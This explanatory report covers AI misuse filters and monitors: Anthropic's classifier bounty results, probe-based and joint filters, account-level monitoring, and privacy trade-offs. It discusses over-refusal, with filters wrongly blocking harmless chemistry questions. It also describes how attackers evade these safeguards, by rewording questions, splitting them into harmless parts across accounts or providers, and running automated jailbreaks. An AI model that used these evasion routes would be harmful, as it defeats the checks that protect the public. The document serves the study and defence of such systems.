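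Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype filter and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets detailed answers to nearly all forbidden questions in a field. About 183 people actively took part, spending an estimated 4,720 hours in total, with a lower estimate of about 3,200. They submitted 113 reports, but none described an attack that got answers to all ten test questions with even half the detail an unrestricted model would give. However, the prototype also refused about 44 percent of ordinary traffic, too much for any company to use it.

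One report that first looked like a universal jailbreak was the result of a software error, which let up to 128 tokens through after the output filter had flagged the answer. Even with a good classifier, a user can therefore get a useful partial answer if the surrounding software stops the output too slowly. Anthropic's *Next Generation Constitutional Classifiers*, a later summary, mentions one universal jailbreak found in a bug bounty programme. This may be the same report or one from a later programme.

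Sharma and colleagues then built a more practical version that covered only chemical weapons. They tested it on thousands of disguised versions of ten forbidden questions, with disguises that were not in the training data. The model's refusal training alone stopped 14 percent of these attempts, and the filters raised this to more than 95 percent. The filters also increased computation by 23.7 percent and the refusal rate on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points. The increase in refusals was measured on a sample of 5,000 conversations, so it represents only about 19 extra refusals.

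The researchers had kept only attempts that worked on an unrestricted model, which partly explains why 86 percent succeeded without the filters. In a random sample of everything the bounty hunters sent, only about 16 percent of attempts worked on a model without refusal training. Refusal training reduced the rate to 14 percent, an input filter to 2 percent, and both filters together to 0.5 percent. Sharma and colleagues attribute the low starting rate to participants who changed the meaning of the question to get past the filter.

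The study also measured how much a user could read before the output filter stopped an answer. In 1.17 percent of 10,000 attempts, a language model judged the text that had already appeared to be harmful. In another 3.3 percent, the system never blocked the answer, so late stops were less common than complete misses. The system could reduce late stops, but not misses, by holding text back until the filter has checked it.

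### Judging the question and answer together

An answer can look harmless by itself and still be harmful as a reply to a particular question. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) found in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that attackers had exploited this to get past the older, separate filters. The researchers replaced those with a single filter that checks the answer in the context of the whole conversation as the model generates it.

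This joint filter cost 50% more to run, so the researchers added a cheaper first stage. A small classifier checks every exchange and passes only suspicious ones to a larger classifier. Frequent false alarms from the small classifier are acceptable because they lead to a second check rather than a refusal.

In the final version, the first stage is a probe that reads activations the chatbot's model already computes. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on a model with 27 billion parameters needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while a separate filter model with only 4 billion parameters would need about 8 billion. The probe passed 5.5 percent of traffic to the second stage, which combined the probe's score with that of a larger classifier to make the decision.

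Bounty hunters searched each version for serious weaknesses, which the researchers defined as jailbreaks that got answers to at least six of eight forbidden questions with at least half the normal detail.

| System | Serious weaknesses | Test queries | Cost compared with older filters | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output filters | 13 | 695,000 | 100% | 0.073% |
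| Joint filter | 2 | 226,000 | 150% | 0.038% |
| Two-stage joint filter | 5 | 569,000 | 28% | 0.036% |
| Probe and joint filter | 1 | 198,000 | 3.5% | 0.050% |

Anthropic puts the final system's added computation at about 1 percent, compared with 23.7 percent for the 2025 filters.

The gain in security is less certain. If the final system were no stronger than the separate filters, a result at least this favourable would still occur about 15 percent of the time. Pooling the three newer systems lowers that figure to about 4 percent, but this calculation still assumes that the queries are comparable, and Anthropic changed the rewards and half of the questions between campaigns.

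Anthropic also says that refusals of harmless requests fell by 87 percent, from 0.38 to 0.05 percent, but these figures come from different filters and different samples of traffic. Compared with Anthropic's own version of the separate filters, the rate fell by about a third, from 0.073 to 0.050 percent. The two joint filters without a probe refused even fewer harmless requests.

The UK AI Security Institute, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the research organisation FAR.AI also tested versions of the system, but Cunningham and colleagues do not report these groups' results separately. They acknowledge that experts outside the bounty programme used automated tools and substantial effort to find universal jailbreaks for the two-stage filter. Zhu and colleagues later found that an automated attack got more than 90 percent of a small set of forbidden biology questions past Anthropic's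 deployed filters. The same filters stopped most other jailbreaks nearly every time. Anthropic's statement that nobody had found a universal jailbreak for its new system therefore appears out of date.

These results suggest that the filters stop most people who try a few known methods, but not a skilled attacker with time and software. The results concern weapons, so they don't show how well the same technique would block questions about an election or a massacre.

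### How many blocked messages are violations

Suppose users send a million messages, of which 1,000 break a rule. A filter catches 95 percent of the violations and wrongly blocks 0.5 percent of the harmless messages. It therefore blocks 950 violations and 4,995 harmless messages, so only 16 percent of the blocked messages are violations. For half of the blocks to be correct, the filter would have to block less than 0.1 percent of harmless messages.

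A second stage can help a lot. If it clears 90 percent of the harmless messages that the first stage flagged and keeps 97 percent of the violations, about 500 harmless messages and 922 violations remain blocked, so 65 percent of the blocks are now correct. This assumes that the second classifier can correct the first one's mistakes. Two classifiers trained on the same examples may make the same mistakes, which is one reason to combine a probe with a separate model. Cunningham and colleagues found that the scores of a probe and a separate model agreed less than those of two separate models, and that the probe and model worked better together.

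Anthropic's final system refused 0.05 percent of traffic, or 500 requests in a million. That is fewer than the 950 violations caught in the example, so either the filter misses many forbidden weapons requests or, more plausibly, such requests are much rarer than one in 1,000. Even with so few refusals, most could be wrong. If only ten requests in a million were violations, at least 98 percent of the 500 refusals would be mistakes.

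That share is easier to justify for a weapons filter, where one missed request could do great harm, than for a filter that blocks answers with wrong registration deadlines.

Wrong blocks also affect some users more than others. The 2025 chemical weapons filters blocked 1.5 percent of the chemistry questions in MMLU, a general knowledge test, but 26 percent of the graduate-level chemistry questions in GPQA. In a sample of harmless chemistry conversations with chatbots, they blocked 3.4 percent, in addition to the 3.6 percent that the model itself refused. The average over all traffic was 0.38 percent, which does not reflect this difference because most people never ask about chemistry. Sharma and colleagues found that larger classifiers made fewer of these mistakes, so part of the problem is that small classifiers lack the capacity to interpret advanced chemistry correctly.

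Even a low error rate adds up for a frequent user. At 0.5 percent per message, someone who sends 100 harmless messages has a 39 percent chance of at least one wrong block, if the errors are independent. At 0.05 percent, the chance is about 5 percent. For a chemist, the filter's errors will not be independent, because the same subject can trigger it repeatedly.

### Monitors that follow a user

A joint filter still checks one conversation at a time, so it can miss a request that someone has split across several. Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, tested whether a user's history would help catch such requests. They wrote 50 biology questions that well-guarded models usually refused and weak models couldn't answer. When they split the questions into smaller, harmless-looking ones, the share that GPT-5 helped answer correctly rose from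 1 to 51 percent.

The researchers first tested Llama Guard on single messages. They measured how often it gave a randomly chosen harmful message a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. Random guessing would do this 50 percent of the time. Llama Guard did it 60 percent of the time for parts of divided questions and 71 percent for ordinary jailbreaks. After training on examples of both, it reached 76 percent for the divided questions and 89 percent for the jailbreaks.

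The monitor keeps up to 30 of the most suspicious messages from each user's history, and a second model judges them together. With Llama 3 70B as the judge, the score rose from 71 percent when judging single messages to 86 percent when judging users. With the smaller Llama Guard, it rose only from 76 to 79 percent, so the history helped mainly when the judge was capable enough to use it.

A monitor that keeps a user's most suspicious messages works better than one that keeps the latest ones, because old evidence stays available. But harmless messages from the same user still made the monitor less precise. A person who uses one account for work, homework and recipes produces many such messages without trying to hide anything.

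A wrong decision also does more harm at this level, because the monitor denies all further requests from a flagged user, while an ordinary filter blocks one message. A company could instead send the case to a human reviewer or restrict only requests on the subject concerned, but both options give a real attacker more time.

#### Linking separate accounts

The 2025 monitor assumes that each person uses only one account. In *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) dropped that assumption and studied AI agents that split hacking tasks across separate accounts. A standard monitor caught these attacks a fifth as often as it caught earlier kinds of attack.

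One alternative scores every request for suspiciousness and groups it with similar requests from other users. When a group contains enough suspicious material, a language model reads several of the requests together and decides whether they belong to one attack. Most requests never reach this step, so the delay is negligible for about 99 percent of traffic.

The researchers mixed the attacks into harmless traffic from coding agents and web chats. With ten harmless conversations for every harmful one, the new monitor caught 81 to 87 percent of attacks and wrongly refused something in 2.4 to 3.1 percent of harmless conversations. The standard monitor caught 75 percent at a similar error rate. With 100 harmless conversations for every harmful one, the new monitor caught 66 percent and the standard one 55 percent, and both made errors in 1.47 percent of harmless conversations.

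An attack counted as caught if the monitor blocked at least one of its harmful requests, so the attacker may have completed some steps before then. The new monitor caught attacks about 30 percent earlier than the standard one, which matters more for an attack with several steps than for a single question.

Real traffic would be much harder to monitor. At the 1.47 percent error rate, a service with a million harmless conversations would interrupt 14,700 of them, and attacks would probably be far rarer than one conversation in 100. The monitor's advantage also shrank as the share of harmless traffic grew. The monitor may be more useful for choosing cases to investigate than for refusing requests automatically.

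Six testers with full access to the monitor's workings then attacked it for two months and exposed weaknesses that led to design changes. The testing also showed, unexpectedly, that the monitor caught ordinary jailbreaks more often as related attempts accumulated, even under different user names, because people tend to reuse variations of the same text.

Each rewording of a request is another chance to get past a filter that checks messages separately. If a monitor groups similar requests, though, each failed wording can make the next one look more suspicious. Providers encourage users to rephrase harmless questions after a false alarm, so a student who does this could raise the same suspicion.

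### Activity outside the monitor

Each defence can check only the text it receives. An input filter checks requests but not answers, a joint filter checks both but only within one conversation, and an account monitor checks only one account. Even a monitor that links accounts relies on similarities between their requests. *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (2026) examines tasks that someone can divide among accounts the provider cannot connect, where each request is one a filter should allow on its own.

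Activity split between providers is even harder to detect. In the 2025 experiments, a weak model on the attacker's side divided the question and assembled the final answer, while the provider of the strong model received only the parts. If an attacker splits the work between two companies' models, neither company could see the other's share by keeping longer records.

Companies could share warnings about accounts or suspicious requests. But they would need a common identifier, such as a phone number or a payment record, to recognise that accounts at different companies belong to the same person. They would have to exchange the requests themselves, or some representation of their meaning, to recognise parts of the same task. Requests to a model running on a personal computer would still go unreported.

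### The privacy cost of longer monitoring

A filter that checks single messages can discard each one afterward, but a monitor that looks back 30 days needs 30 days of messages, or some record of them. People ask chatbots about illnesses, debts and relationships, so this record can reveal far more than the violations the monitor is meant to detect.

A monitor that keeps the most suspicious messages keeps a biased sample of what a user wrote. It is more likely to keep a novelist's questions about poison than the same person's questions about grammar. Someone who later reads only the stored messages could get a badly distorted picture of the user.

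Linking accounts extends the problem to people who have done nothing unusual. The 2026 monitor stores suspicious requests from many users and may show some of them to the judge model when it evaluates someone else, so a harmless request can be used as evidence about a stranger. The company also has to protect the stored requests from theft and decide how to respond when a court or government demands them.

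Providers can reduce these drawbacks, but doing so usually weakens detection. They can delete records sooner, which helps a patient attacker. They can keep only scores, but then a judge model can't read the messages together to find the connection between them. Checking identity documents would make it harder to open many accounts, but would link every question to a named person.

The best compromise is probably to limit long-term monitoring to a few grave subjects. A provider could discard most messages after a quick check and keep only those about subjects such as weapons. Political topics should be excluded, because in some countries stored records of users' messages would be more dangerous than the model's answers.

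### Why a narrow rule is easier to defend

A rule against helping people make chemical weapons has a fairly clear boundary. Sharma and colleagues could base theirs on chemicals listed in an international treaty and on specific activities, such as production and delivery, and could also write a long list of permitted chemistry. Difficult cases remain, as the errors on graduate-level questions show, but people can usually explain why an example is permitted or prohibited.

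A ban on a political subject rarely has such a boundary. The same names and dates appear in school lessons, news reports, official speeches and criticism of the government. China's standard for AI services requires models to answer some questions about politics and history and refuse others, so a filter can't rely on recognising the subject alone. The boundary also changes with events. A foreign minister's name may be harmless until he disappears from public view, and examples about him written a month earlier will then be wrongly labelled.

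Anthropic's results suggest that filters refuse more traffic when their policy is broader. The improved 2025 filters refused an additional 0.38 percent of traffic when they covered only chemical weapons. With a policy that also covered biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, filters built by the same method wrongly refused about 1.74 percent. The two policies may have differed in other ways, so breadth may not explain the whole difference. A ban on political criticism would cover more of ordinary conversation than even the broader policy, which leaves out almost all of it.

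The amount of information an attacker needs matters just as much. Sharma and colleagues illustrate this with a simplified model of a scientific process in which every step has to succeed. They assume that a step succeeds 95 percent of the time with a fully detailed answer and 50 percent of the time with half the detail. They also assume, based on their best tester, that an attacker gets full detail 60 percent of the time and half the detail otherwise, which gives each step a 77 percent chance of success.

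The filters therefore reduce the chance of success from 95 to 77 percent for a single step, but from 60 to 7 percent over ten steps. These figures are only an illustration, because real steps are not independent and a person can ask again after a failure. They still show how an imperfect filter can seriously hinder a long technical project.

A user can often get political information in a single step. Someone who wants to know whether soldiers shot protesters in 1989 needs only one sentence, and a partial answer may contain it. The user can also try many wordings, because a question about a well-known event can be asked naturally in many ways and needs little technical detail.

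When a rule is narrow, developers can also remove much of the dangerous material from the training data. This is rarely practical for a political subject.

A broad ban may still be enforceable. Anthropic's prototype was very hard to break partly because it refused 44 percent of ordinary traffic. A company that competes for customers can't accept that, but one that fears its government more than its users' complaints might accept many wrong refusals on political subjects. The ban would then work mainly because the chatbot also refused harmless questions about history.
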